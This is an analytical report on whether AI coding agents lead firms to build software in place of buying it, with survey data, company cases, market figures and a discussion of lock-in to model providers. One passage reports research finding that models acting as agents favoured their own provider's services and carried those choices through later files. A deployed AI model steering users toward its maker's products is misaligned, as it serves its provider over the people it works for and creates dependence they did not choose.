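A growing share of new software imitates commercial products. The phrase "open source alternative" appeared in the descriptions of 3.3 per 100,000 new projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in 2022 and 11.9 per 100,000 in the latest twelve months. Malo and colleagues also chose 12 commercial products in advance and searched for substitutes. A broad search found 575, a third of them created since February 2025, but these probably include poor matches because the search relied partly on keywords. A stricter search, limited to established projects that named the product they were built to replace, found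 45. All six candidates to replace Screen Studio, a simple screen recorder, appeared after February 2025, which fits the expectation that narrow tools will be replaced first.

The new software may go unused. Malo and colleagues cite a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools increased the number of code changes more than the number of finished releases. The study also found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

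### What 2.6 million lines of code amounted to

The Craft suite shows that a large body of code can still be far from a product. The table compares six of its 12 applications, using the developers' own readiness ratings and figures from the first 12 days.

| Application | Product it imitates | Lines of code | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Adobe Photoshop | 443,000 | 45% |
| VectorCraft | Adobe Illustrator | 371,000 | 62% |
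| LightCraft | Adobe Lightroom | 209,000 | 61% |
| WordCraft | Microsoft Word | 155,000 | 60% |
| CADCraft | Autodesk AutoCAD | 146,000 | 38% |
| GridCraft | Microsoft Excel | 114,000 | 50% |

PhotoCraft has nearly three times as much code as WordCraft but a lower rating. The products they imitate differ in size, and the developers rated their own work, so small differences in rating mean little. Still, the amount of code is a poor guide to how much work remains.

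The suite also had almost 31,000 automated tests. Between 47% and 87% of the automated runs that build and check the code succeeded, depending on the application. Some failures are normal, because the runs include changes that outsiders had only proposed. More than 2,000 people outside the project filed bug reports and requests, and the suite's files had 4.1 million downloads, though that number includes automatic updates. Press reviewers complained about missing features and heavy memory use.

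A firm building software for itself needs only the features its own staff use, so its task is easier than that of the Craft developers, who set out to match whole products. But the software must still be reliable, and the Craft developers had not yet achieved that.

### National accounts show no shift to building

A large-scale shift from buying software to building it might show up in national statistics. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides private investment in software into packaged products, custom software that firms commission from outsiders, and software that firms write for themselves. Malo and colleagues report the packaged and in-house shares, and custom software makes up the rest.

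| Share of US software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged products | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom software from outsiders | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software written in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The in-house share fell slightly while the packaged share rose, the opposite of what we would expect if firms were building more of their own software. But the bureau values in-house software by what firms pay their developers, because it isn't sold and has no price. Suppose a firm pays ten programmers a total of $1.5 million a year, and agents help them write twice as much software. The firm's measured in-house investment is still $1.5 million. If it then lets two of them go, the figure drops to $1.2 million, even if the remaining eight write more than the ten did before they had agents. A tool that a warehouse manager makes with an agent in an afternoon would probably not count at all.

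But the valuation method distorts only the figures for in-house software. If many firms had stopped buying packaged software, spending on it should have fallen or at least grown more slowly than the rest, and it did neither. A large wave of cancellations before the end of 2025 is therefore unlikely. The figures don't rule one out in 2026, when firms had better agents and most of the cancellations described below took place.

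The 2.6-point fall in custom software may be a sign that agents compete with outside programmers before they compete with products. Declines at freelance marketplaces fit that idea. Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI. Upwork's active clients fell by 4.1%. Both companies also sell many services unrelated to software, so these declines are only weak evidence.

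Malo and colleagues found no general move away from commercial products among Mac users who install programs through a tool called Homebrew. Yearly installs of Postman, a commercial tool for developers, more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. An open-source rival, Bruno, grew from almost nothing to 54% of Postman's installs, but its developers started it before ChatGPT existed. US software publishers also employed nearly as many people in August 2026 (652,900) as at their peak in late 2022 (664,300).

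### What five surveys asked

National accounts can't record a purchase that never happened, but researchers can ask about it in a survey. The best-known figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting company McKinsey in May and June. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked its users why they build software for their own organisations, and 13,338 of those who do so answered. *The build vs. buy shift* (McKeon, 2026) reports a survey of 817 people in late 2025 by Retool, which sells tools for building internal software and had its own customers among the respondents. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) covers 534 senior US leaders. Both EY and McKinsey sell advice on using AI. Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference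 Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) covers 830 IT decision-makers worldwide. Futurum sells research and publicity to technology companies.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues for McKinsey | People at organisations that regularly use AI | Their organisation decided against buying at least one product or feature because coding agents could build it | 32% |
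| Stack Overflow | Developers who build for their own organisation | They build to replace a paid vendor | 18.6% |
| McKeon for Retool | People who build software at work | Their team replaced functions of at least one rented tool | 35% |
| EY | Leaders of organisations that invest in AI | Their organisation has or is piloting a programme to build software with AI | 87% |
| Futurum Group | IT decision-makers | They prefer to build most applications | 56.0% |

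McKinsey's question comes closest to the make-or-buy decision, but the words "at least one" make the answer hard to interpret. A company that skipped buying one small feature counts the same as one that stopped buying software altogether. Suppose a typical organisation considers 20 software purchases a year and has a 2% chance each time of building instead. The chance that it builds at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. These invented numbers would produce almost exactly McKinsey's result, even though vendors lost only one sale in fifty.

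The answers to McKinsey's survey also differ by industry. The share was 41% in technology and 39% among healthcare providers and payers, but 19% in insurance and 17% in the public sector. Under Klotz's scheme, regulated industries should build less, which fits insurance but not healthcare. Only 47 respondents from healthcare and 40 from insurance answered the question, so both figures could easily be off by more than ten points. Deciding not to buy a scheduling dashboard also doesn't mean a hospital has replaced its patient records system.

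Retool's 35% and McKinsey's 32% describe different groups. Retool surveyed people who already build software, many of whom would have little reason to use its products if they preferred to buy. A firm can also replace some of a tool's functions without cancelling it. Others now repeat the figure without these qualifications. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*, for example, gives it as the share of enterprises that have replaced a tool. Stack Overflow also surveyed people who build software, and far fewer of them were replacing vendors. Most wrote small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%), much of which no vendor would have sold them.

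EY's 87% counts pilots, so it mostly measures ambition. In the same survey, 72% of leaders whose organisations invest in AI reported problems slowing their in-house projects, including security weaknesses and employees building tools without the IT department's knowledge. EY also found that 98% of respondents reported a positive return on their AI spending, while in McKinsey's survey only 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to AI. The questions differ, but the gap is a reason to treat executives' answers about AI projects with caution.

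In the second half of 2025, Futurum found that 56.6% of decision-makers preferred to build most applications. In its next survey 56.0% did, a difference well within sampling error. These preferences seem to predict behaviour poorly, since US firms put only 13.3% of their software investment into programs they write themselves.

Overall, the surveys make it likely that many organisations have skipped a purchase, but none of them measured how much money vendors lost.

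### Firms that cancelled

*The Information*, a technology news outlet, found five small companies that left Salesforce or HubSpot within six months and built replacements with AI. Both vendors sell software for customer records. PYMNTS repeats several of the cases. Atonom, a start-up in Utah, dropped a $40,000 Salesforce contract for an application it expects to run for $1,200 a year. Its chief revenue officer explained that nobody there had made full use of Salesforce. Greenleaf Management, a property investor with 55 employees, saves about $100,000 a year and spends about $300 a month on its new application. 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, adds that Greenleaf had also been paying an employee and an outside consultant to look after its Salesforce account, costs that comparisons of subscription prices leave out.

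These figures can also leave out the cost of building the software. The Seattle Seawolves, a rugby club, replaced both Salesforce and its ticketing system and cut software spending by about $100,000. According to 李, this took four engineers four months. If they worked on nothing else and each cost the club $10,000 a month (an invented figure), the project cost $160,000, or more than a year and a half of savings. The club may well save money in the end, but not as soon as the fall in its software bill suggests. Greenleaf's $300 a month may also leave out the time its staff spend on fixes.

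The cost comparison is simpler for a very small tool. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes leaving Shoutout, a product that had changed owners twice and whose billing page had been broken since 2023. The new owners apparently expected customers to keep paying without any further investment in the product, and customers might have done so before coding agents existed.

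Larger companies have mostly announced tests and plans. *AI Replacing SaaS* (Bennatti, 2026) lists six publicly traded companies whose managers spoke between April and June 2026 about moving away from outside software. Only Palantir said plainly that it had finished replacing a specific type of system, its customer database, and it used a product it sells. GoDaddy was testing its own product as a replacement for smaller tools. At Jack Henry, which supplies banking technology, an employee without technical training built a travel application, so the company didn't have to license one. The other three described shifts in progress or software still in trials.

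The kinds of software involved mostly match Klotz's scheme. IDC's *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026) reports, from conversations with chief information officers, that large firms aren't considering writing their own core accounting or personnel systems, but might build tools around them, for example to plan deliveries or manage pay reviews. IDC sells research to software vendors, though this finding isn't especially favorable to them. The health insurer Curative is an exception. Activant Capital, an investment firm that had expected regulated industries to be the last to build their own software, reports that Curative has chosen to build and plans to cut its spending on rented software by 80% in a year. No results are available yet.

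### Sanofi's 80%

Reports of companies replacing vendors' software mention Sanofi, a French drug maker, more often than any other large company. Sanofi has been using ServiceNow, whose software handles requests to IT departments, such as reports of broken equipment. PYMNTS reports that Sanofi is cutting 80% of its ServiceNow use and aims to save at least $10 million a year. 李 describes the target differently, as moving 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outsourcing companies now do. By that account, Sanofi could reach its goal mainly by dropping outsourcers, and ServiceNow might keep much of its business with Sanofi. Either way, the 80% is still a target, and Emmanuel Frenehard, Sanofi's chief digital officer, said the change had met considerable resistance within his own team.

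Sanofi is building AI agents with the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. It runs them on software from a start-up called Elementum and data held with Snowflake, a data-storage company. It is also relying more on SAP, the German maker of accounting and planning systems. 龙, in *美国企业IT采购的变化*, explains that Sanofi's agents now work with SAP's to audit purchase orders, a job that an Indian outsourcing company used to do.

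In Computer Weekly's *Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer, Sanofi*, Frenehard says he wants employees to reach the company's roughly 2,500 systems through a single assistant, Concierge, that carries out tasks across several systems at once. He distinguishes this from writing custom software, which he calls hard. About 65,000 of Sanofi's more than 80,000 employees already use Concierge each month. Sanofi built it instead of buying a finished product, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which hosts it. Most of the underlying systems still belong to vendors. If the plan works, employees will see much less of those vendors' products, but Sanofi will keep paying for them unless the assistant makes them unnecessary.

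### What replaced Klarna's software

In 2024 the payments company Klarna dropped Salesforce's customer database and Workday's personnel software. It replaced them partly with other vendors' products, though many news reports concluded that AI had replaced both. *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that the company confirmed moving its personnel system to Deel, another vendor. For customer records, Klarna combined outside products with tools of its own. It also remained a Salesforce customer because it kept Slack, a messaging service that Salesforce owns.

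Klarna brought its scattered data together in an internal system based on Neo4j, a commercial database designed to store connections between records. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wrote in a post quoted by ITPro, "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM" (a large language model). The Stack's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS* adds that Klarna used language models to build an application on top of the system, so that employees can query the data in ordinary language. Klarna left several software vendors by merging systems and switching suppliers as well as by building software. It made these decisions before Claude Code appeared, so its case is weak evidence about what coding agents have changed.

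Other companies have also switched from one vendor to another. Utila, a start-up that manages cryptocurrency, dropped ten small vendors and halved its software budget, but 龙 reports that it moved the work to agents and software from another start-up, Swan AI. Harmonic, a company in McKeon's report, rebuilt a $20,000-a-year product in Retool because the vendor's support was too slow, and it now runs 33 applications there. Both companies may simply have found a cheaper or more flexible supplier.

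### A team that went back

Published cases of in-house software failing to replace a vendor's are rare. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) relays one from July 2026, about a team that built its own replacement for Linear, a product for tracking software projects. The person who built it led quality testing and was not a developer. The team went back to Linear because maintaining its own tool took too much time from its actual work.

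The report comes second-hand from a social-media post and doesn't name the company, so nobody can check how good the tool was. The reason given, that the tool was cheap to write but expensive to maintain, is still believable because it fits the five-year cost example. Project tracking also has strong vendors and low prices, so even a few hours of upkeep a month can cost more than a subscription.

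*Klarna Claims AI Will Replace Workday*, an older podcast page by a personnel-software analyst, asserts that many companies much bigger than Klarna have tried to build such systems and then returned to vendors, but it names none of them, which makes the claim harder to assess. More of these projects have probably failed than anyone has reported, because managers have little reason to announce failures. The successes reported in *The Information* were also at most six months old, too new to have needed much of their upkeep.

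### Share prices and vendors' results

Investors reacted long before purchasing data showed a change. According to IDC, fear that customers would write their own applications triggered the steep fall in software shares in February 2026, after Anthropic released new coding capabilities. One Layer Deeper's *The Vibe-it-yourself fallacy* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $2 trillion within weeks.

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall a long way before any customer leaves. In a standard simple model, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the annual profit growth they expect. If investors expect a hypothetical vendor to earn $100 million next year and its profits to grow 5% a year, and they require a 10% return, the vendor is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $2 billion. If they cut their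 growth forecast to 3.3% but still expect $100 million next year, its value drops to about $1.5 billion. That 25% fall is the same size as the software index's fall in the first quarter.

The fall in share prices also doesn't show which threat investors had in mind. Besides home-built software, IDC describes a threat that customers may keep the vendor's product but let agents operate it instead of employees. A vendor that charges per user would then lose income even though its customer had built no replacement. Interest rates and general market moves also affect share prices.

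Vendors' own figures from 2026 show little sign of customers leaving. ServiceNow reported a renewal rate of 97% for the first quarter, according to PYMNTS. Columbus' *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced* (2026), a consulting company's newsletter, reports that Salesforce had $11 billion in revenue in its latest quarter and calls the quarter its strongest in four years. That quarter ended in July, after the small-company cancellations, but losing a few $40,000 contracts would make no visible difference to revenue of that size.

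Renewal rates also lag behind customers' decisions. Companies often sign software contracts for several years, so a customer that finished its own tool in spring 2026 might not leave until 2028. A customer that renews for half as many users may still count as a renewal, depending on the vendor's method. Firms that never signed a contract aren't in the figures, which is one reason McKinsey's 32% and ServiceNow's 97% can both be correct.

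Some evidence suggests that firms are building on top of their vendors' software more than they are replacing it. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors that agents' use of its applications had grown sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits what Sanofi is doing with SAP. Vendors have also started to charge for this use. According to PYMNTS, ServiceNow, SAP and Workday now make outside agents reach customers' data through metered connections. A firm that writes its own agents can therefore still face hold-up from the vendor that keeps its records.

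Malo and colleagues propose tests of whether replacement is spreading. By 2028, new surveys should show whether more than 18.6% of in-house builders are replacing paid vendors. By 2031, vendors of narrow tools should face more pressure on prices and renewals than vendors whose products are hard to copy. If agents keep improving but direct measures of replacement stay flat, they accept that the strong form of their warning is wrong, which would mean customers had been paying mostly for things other than code.

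## What does a firm that builds with AI come to depend on?

A firm that replaces a rented product with its own code no longer depends on that product's vendor. But it needs a coding agent to change the code, and the agent usually runs on another company's model. Klotz calls building software with AI a hybrid, no longer a pure hierarchy, because the firm owns the code but rents the means of producing it.

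### Renting the means of production

Klotz lists four ways a model differs from an ordinary programming tool: its cost depends on use, its provider can see the firm's code and business logic, its output varies, and its abilities change quickly.

When a firm pays for a model by usage, the provider's prices affect the cost of every change the firm makes to its software. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If an agent read 2 million tokens and wrote 100,000 to add a feature (invented amounts), the feature would cost $20 plus $5, or $25. If the provider then doubled its prices, the next such feature would cost $50. Prices can also fall. With the same release, Anthropic made a 75% cut to its charge for text that the model has already processed.

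An agent has to read a program to change it, so the provider receives the source code and often the reasons behind it. The code of a wholesaler's pricing tool might contain the discounts the wholesaler gives its best customers. Klotz thinks this reveals much more than storing data with a cloud company does. The contract determines what the provider may do with the code. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company does not train its models on code or prompts that commercial customers send to Claude Code. OpenAI makes a similar promise to business customers, which applies unless they opt in to training.

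Providers may still store what they receive. OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can get "zero data retention", under which the provider deletes the text once it has answered. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so the company needs to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Its staff can read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags a possible harm. Customers with zero data retention had to either give it up wherever they used these models or stay with older ones.

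On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero retention. Two weeks later, after business customers objected, Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). But in November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default. Eligible customers could use zero retention temporarily for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduced a system that lets them keep the stored data on infrastructure they control. Anthropic may also withdraw this exception. The terms changed after customers had already adopted Anthropic's models, which is how hold-up begins, but OpenAI's better offer probably helped them get some of the old terms back.

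The same request to a model can produce different results on different days. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness. A firm can deal with this fairly easily when an agent writes code, because it can test one version and keep it, but if a model makes a fresh judgement about every customer, the firm has to keep checking those judgements.

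Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months in 2026. A firm gets the improvements without developing them, but it has to keep reconsidering which tasks to give an agent and how closely to check the results.

A firm can avoid per-token charges and keep its code private by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Klotz notes that these models lag behind the best commercial ones, so the firm becomes more independent but gets weaker results. It still relies on somebody to develop the next version.

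"Hybrid" may be too strong a word for this arrangement. Klotz applies it to any activity that combines internal control over some elements with market purchases of others. By that definition, a bakery that owns its ovens and buys electricity would be a hybrid. Williamson's hybrids are closer to long partnerships, in which both sides have something to lose and have agreed how to adapt. A firm that pays by the token and can leave at any time is making a market purchase, and a large provider would lose little if it left. Klotz expects the arrangement to seem ordinary eventually, as cloud computing now does. To judge how serious the dependence is, we need to know what would stop working without the model and how much the firm has invested in one provider.

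### Needing a model to build and needing one to run

Development-time dependence means a firm needs a model to write or change its software, but not to run it. Run-time dependence means it needs a model each time the software runs.

Suppose an agent writes a tool that adds up a retailer's sales by region every Monday and emails a chart to the managers. The finished tool is ordinary code, so it keeps working if the provider withdraws the model. The retailer notices the loss only when it wants to change the tool, for example to add a region. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all customers for almost three weeks, according to Jetstream Security (2026). If the tool needs one change a quarter, at a random time, the chance of needing it during a 19-day gap is 19 in 91, or about 21%. Even then, the retailer could probably wait or use another model.

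An insurer's claims desk is another example, again with invented numbers. A model reads the letters, invoices and photographs in each file and proposes a decision, which a clerk checks. Twenty clerks can each check 50 claims a day, enough for the 1,000 that arrive. Without the model, the clerks can handle only 15 each, or 300 in total. The backlog then grows by 700 claims a day and reaches 7,000 after two working weeks.

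The insurer can reduce its run-time dependence by having a model write code for the parts of the job that follow fixed rules. Trooskens and colleagues tested how soon this pays off. (Five of the nine work for XY.AI Labs, a company with a stake in the approach.) Their break-even formula is:

n = G / (r − c)

Here G is the number of tokens a model uses to write the program, r is the number it would use per transaction if it did the work itself, and c is the number used per transaction by the finished program, which may still call a model for some steps. In one test, software had to turn 400 requests into correctly filled-in commands. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, and c was zero. Doing the work with a model each time took roughly 550 tokens per request, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests, and 57 times fewer after 1,000. The program completed 96% of the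 tasks.

The second test used 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of companies. Ordinary code controlled the order of the steps, but it had to call a model to read each invoice. This version scored 80.0% on key fields such as the date and the total, the same score as a model doing the whole job. Here c is no longer zero, and the process stops if the model is unavailable.

The claims desk is more like the invoices. Code can check whether a policy was valid and calculate the payment, but a model still has to read a handwritten letter. Moving the fixed rules into code would lower the insurer's bill and make its decisions easier to audit. For the retailer, the separation can be complete. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a design in which a model writes the analysis code but never receives the data, so an agent could build the reporting tool without seeing any sales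 figures.

A firm that depends on AI providers to build its software can come to depend on them to run it too, without anyone at the firm planning it. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming scenarios that required an outside service, such as translation or data storage, for which several companies had comparable products. They tested ten models linked to a company that sells such services, including models from Google, OpenAI and Amazon. They also tested three models without such links to measure how often a model would choose each company anyway.

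When the models only answered a prompt, six of the ten chose services from their own provider or its partner significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents on a ten-file project, the largest gap was 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to carry over to later files. In the strongest case, an agent that had used its provider's service in the first file did so again in 90.3% of later files, even though those files did unrelated tasks. If the retailer asked for a written summary under its sales chart, an agent might add a call to its own provider's model, and that part of the report would fail whenever the model was unavailable. The retailer can guard against this by specifying which services the agent may use and checking what the finished code calls.

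### What a firm accumulates

A firm that works with agents for a year accumulates much more than code. How tightly this ties it to one provider depends on asset specificity, of which Williamson distinguished several kinds. Specific physical assets are designed for a particular partner, like a mould for one carmaker's parts. Specific human assets are skills that people acquire by working with that partner. Dedicated assets are more general, but the firm invests in them only because it expects a lot of business from the partner, as when a supplier extends its factory for one large customer.

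These categories don't fit software exactly. The table below counts files and trained models as physical assets because they exist independently of the staff. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Asset | Williamson's category | How specific to one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Physical | Low, unless it calls the provider's services |
| Tests | Physical | Very low |
| Instruction files | Physical | Low for plain text, higher for commands tied to one agent |
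| Prompts tuned to a model | Physical | Medium |
| Stored agent memory | Physical | Low in the firm's own files, high in the provider's storage |
| Fine-tuned models | Physical | High, unless the original model is open-weight |
| Connectors | Physical | Low if they follow a shared standard |
| Permissions and approvals | Dedicated | Medium to high |
| Staff habits | Human | Low to medium |

Code runs the same way whichever model wrote it, and tests make it easier to switch models, because the new model can use them to check its changes. Instruction files describe how a project is organised, which commands an agent should run and what it should leave alone. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) lists other things that build up around the code, including rules about which tools an agent may use and "hooks", which run automatically at set points in its work. Another model can read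 plain-language instructions, but hooks and commands may work only with one coding agent.

Some coding agents are built to let users switch models. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven agents, and three of them (OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent) can reach more than 100 models through the same software. Agents still have to adjust for differences between models. Aider keeps separate settings for over 350 models, and another agent, OpenCode, has about 1,400 lines of code to handle differences between vendors. A firm that uses such an agent leaves most of this adjustment to the agent's developers.

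A firm can tune a prompt by trying many wordings and keeping the one that works best with its model, but a tuned prompt is harder to move to another model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved tuned prompts between models in 49 combinations. The new model solved more chess puzzles with the tuned prompt than without it in 31 cases, and fewer in 16. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five others worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by 1.4% on average. Chess puzzles and reasoning tests are quite different from work such as handling insurance claims, but both results suggest that a firm can't count on keeping the benefits of tuning when it switches models. It would still get the new model's ordinary performance, and it could tune again if it had kept a good set of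 test cases.

Agent memory, the notes an agent saves about earlier work, is easy to move if the firm keeps it in its own files. If the provider stores it, the firm can move only what the provider lets it export. Connectors, which link a model to a firm's other systems, are easier to reuse when they follow a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol.

A fine-tuned model is one that a firm has trained further on its own examples, such as past claims and the decisions on them. If the original model's provider doesn't release its parameters, the firm can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere, but it can take the examples and pay to train another model. With an open-weight model, the firm can keep both the examples and the fine-tuned model.

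The permissions a firm sets up with a provider are easy to overlook because they involve little technology. Before a model reads customers' files, a careful firm reviews the provider's security, agrees terms and decides what the model may access. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* explains that the company enables zero retention separately for each organisation after checking that it qualifies, and OpenAI also requires approval. A firm that switches providers has to repeat much of this work.

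Staff habits seem to transfer fairly well between providers. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. Spending less time writing code was reported by 82% of participants, and their work shifted towards directing and checking what AI produced. Those skills are useful with any provider's agent, though people also learn the quirks of the one they use every day.

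Klotz considers this lock-in milder than lock-in to a SaaS vendor, because several providers offer comparable models and the firm keeps its code. That is convincing for the retailer, because almost nothing in its reporting tool is specific to one provider. It is less convincing for the claims desk if the insurer has tuned its prompts, trained a model on past claims and stored years of notes with the provider. Those investments would expose the insurer to hold-up, and code is only a small part of them.

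### Code that nobody on the staff understands

Programmers learn how software works by writing it, so when an agent writes it instead, a firm can end up with working software that nobody there understands. Researchers call this missing knowledge "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt". In Grossman and Hart's terms, the firm then has the owner's right to change the code, but it needs a capable model to use that right.

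Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this gap in a study of 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone, produced a second with a chatbot and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

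| | Own code | Code made with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot had saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors afterwards. For tasks this small, the time saved seems to outweigh the loss of understanding. But the test took place in the same session as the programming, and the chatbot used a fairly small model that sometimes needed help. People who ask a modern agent for a whole application work less with the code and may not look at it again for a year.

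*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished faster and with better results, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

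Everyone then had to add features without the agent, as a firm would if it lost access to its model. Those who had used the agent still did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that first version. Beginners with the agent had also produced code as accurate as the experts' while understanding less of it, so a manager can't tell from a working program whether its maker could repair it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model now. A better model would probably write better code, but there is little reason to think its users would learn more.

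Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) found that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, improved people's performance on existing code but not their understanding of it. Oertel and colleagues summarise two more experiments. Shen and Tamkin tested 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Unlike a loss of familiarity with one program, this loss of skill would carry over to the developers' next project. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people, though some performed well only while they had AI.

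In workplaces, losing some understanding of the code can lead to losing more. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then depends on reliable access to AI for repairs. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes developers who come to rely on AI for decisions they can't evaluate themselves. It also relays practitioners' advice to have developers explain each change in their own words before accepting it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that shared team conventions help too, presumably because code that follows familiar rules is easier to navigate.

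More complex code would make all of this worse, but much of the 41% rise in complexity in projects that adopted agents came from the projects getting bigger. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that code in projects using the coding tool Cursor was about 9% more complex than code in other projects of similar size and activity. It estimates that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the gain in speed.

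Firms have also never understood their software completely. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no one person has to know a whole system as long as the team together knows enough to change it safely. A firm that rents its software knows nothing about the code, but the vendor employs people who are supposed to understand it. With agent-written code, there may be no one in that role.

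### Would any good model do?

If any good model can read any code, a firm whose staff can't maintain its software depends on having a capable model, but not on the company whose model wrote the software. The firm could take its code to another provider.

Experiments support this, though only indirectly. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had four models solve programming tasks twice, once starting from code that people had written and once from the model's own. Across four sets of tasks, the models did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested also did worse on their own code, except when it passed all earlier tests. If models wrote in a style that only they could follow, they should have done better on their own code than on code written by people. Neither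 team tested the most relevant case, in which one provider's model takes over code written by another's.

Agents can also do much of the work of switching providers, such as rewriting hooks, rebuilding connectors and retuning prompts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in disappears once agents can do this work cheaply, if the work is all that keeps a firm from leaving. A firm can still be locked in by a fine-tuned model that the provider won't release, or by a security review that people have to approve.

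A new model also can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down. It can identify the rule in the claims software that sends every claim above $5,000 to a second clerk, but not whether a regulator required this or a manager chose the figure years ago. An employee who knew the reason could tell the model whether the rule was safe to change. Without such an employee, the firm would have the same problem with its current provider's model, unless that model's stored memory included the reason.

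The reply is therefore right about most code but only partly right about a process like the claims desk. Even for code, a firm can switch models only if a competing one is good enough for the job. Dozens of models might be able to work on a simple reporting tool, including open-weight ones that the retailer could run itself. If only the best two or three models can safely change a large system, its owner has just two or three possible suppliers.

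## Has dependence moved from many vendors to a few model providers?

Clemons, Reddi and Row (1993) predicted in *The Impact of Information Technology on the Organization of Economic Activity* that computers would lead firms to outsource more of their work, but to a smaller set of long-term partners. They called this the "move to the middle".

Clemons and colleagues argued that computer links make outsourcing safer. To coordinate closely with a supplier, a firm traditionally had to share a site with it or train staff to work with it, and these supplier-specific investments exposed the firm to hold-up. A computer link is easier to reuse with another supplier, and it helps the buyer check that the supplier is keeping to the contract. The firm can then benefit from the lower costs of large specialist producers. Clemons and colleagues thought buyers would settle on only a few of these producers,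 partly because both sides get better at working together with practice.

### Why a buyer might want fewer suppliers

Many firms cut their number of suppliers, though we might expect a firm to use more, and pick the best one for each order, if computers make each supplier cheaper to deal with. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Organizational Partnerships and the Virtual Corporation*, cite Helper's finding that the average number of suppliers in the car industry fell by 25% between 1983 and 1988.

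Bakos and Brynjolfsson had already proposed an explanation in *Information Technology, Incentives, and the Optimal Number of Suppliers* (1993), where they applied Grossman and Hart's reasoning about incomplete contracts to the number of suppliers. Buyers want quality, quick responses and new ideas, which are hard to write into a contract, so a supplier invests in them only if it has enough bargaining power to keep some of the gain.

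Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier could spend $40,000 on an improvement that its contract doesn't cover and that would be worth $100,000 to the buyer. If the buyer has no other supplier, the two later split the $100,000 evenly, so the supplier recovers its investment and makes a profit. If five suppliers could offer the same improvement, the buyer can make them compete until each expects only $10,000. None of them then invests, and the buyer gets nothing. In this example, the buyer does better with one supplier, even though it has to give up a larger share of the gain.

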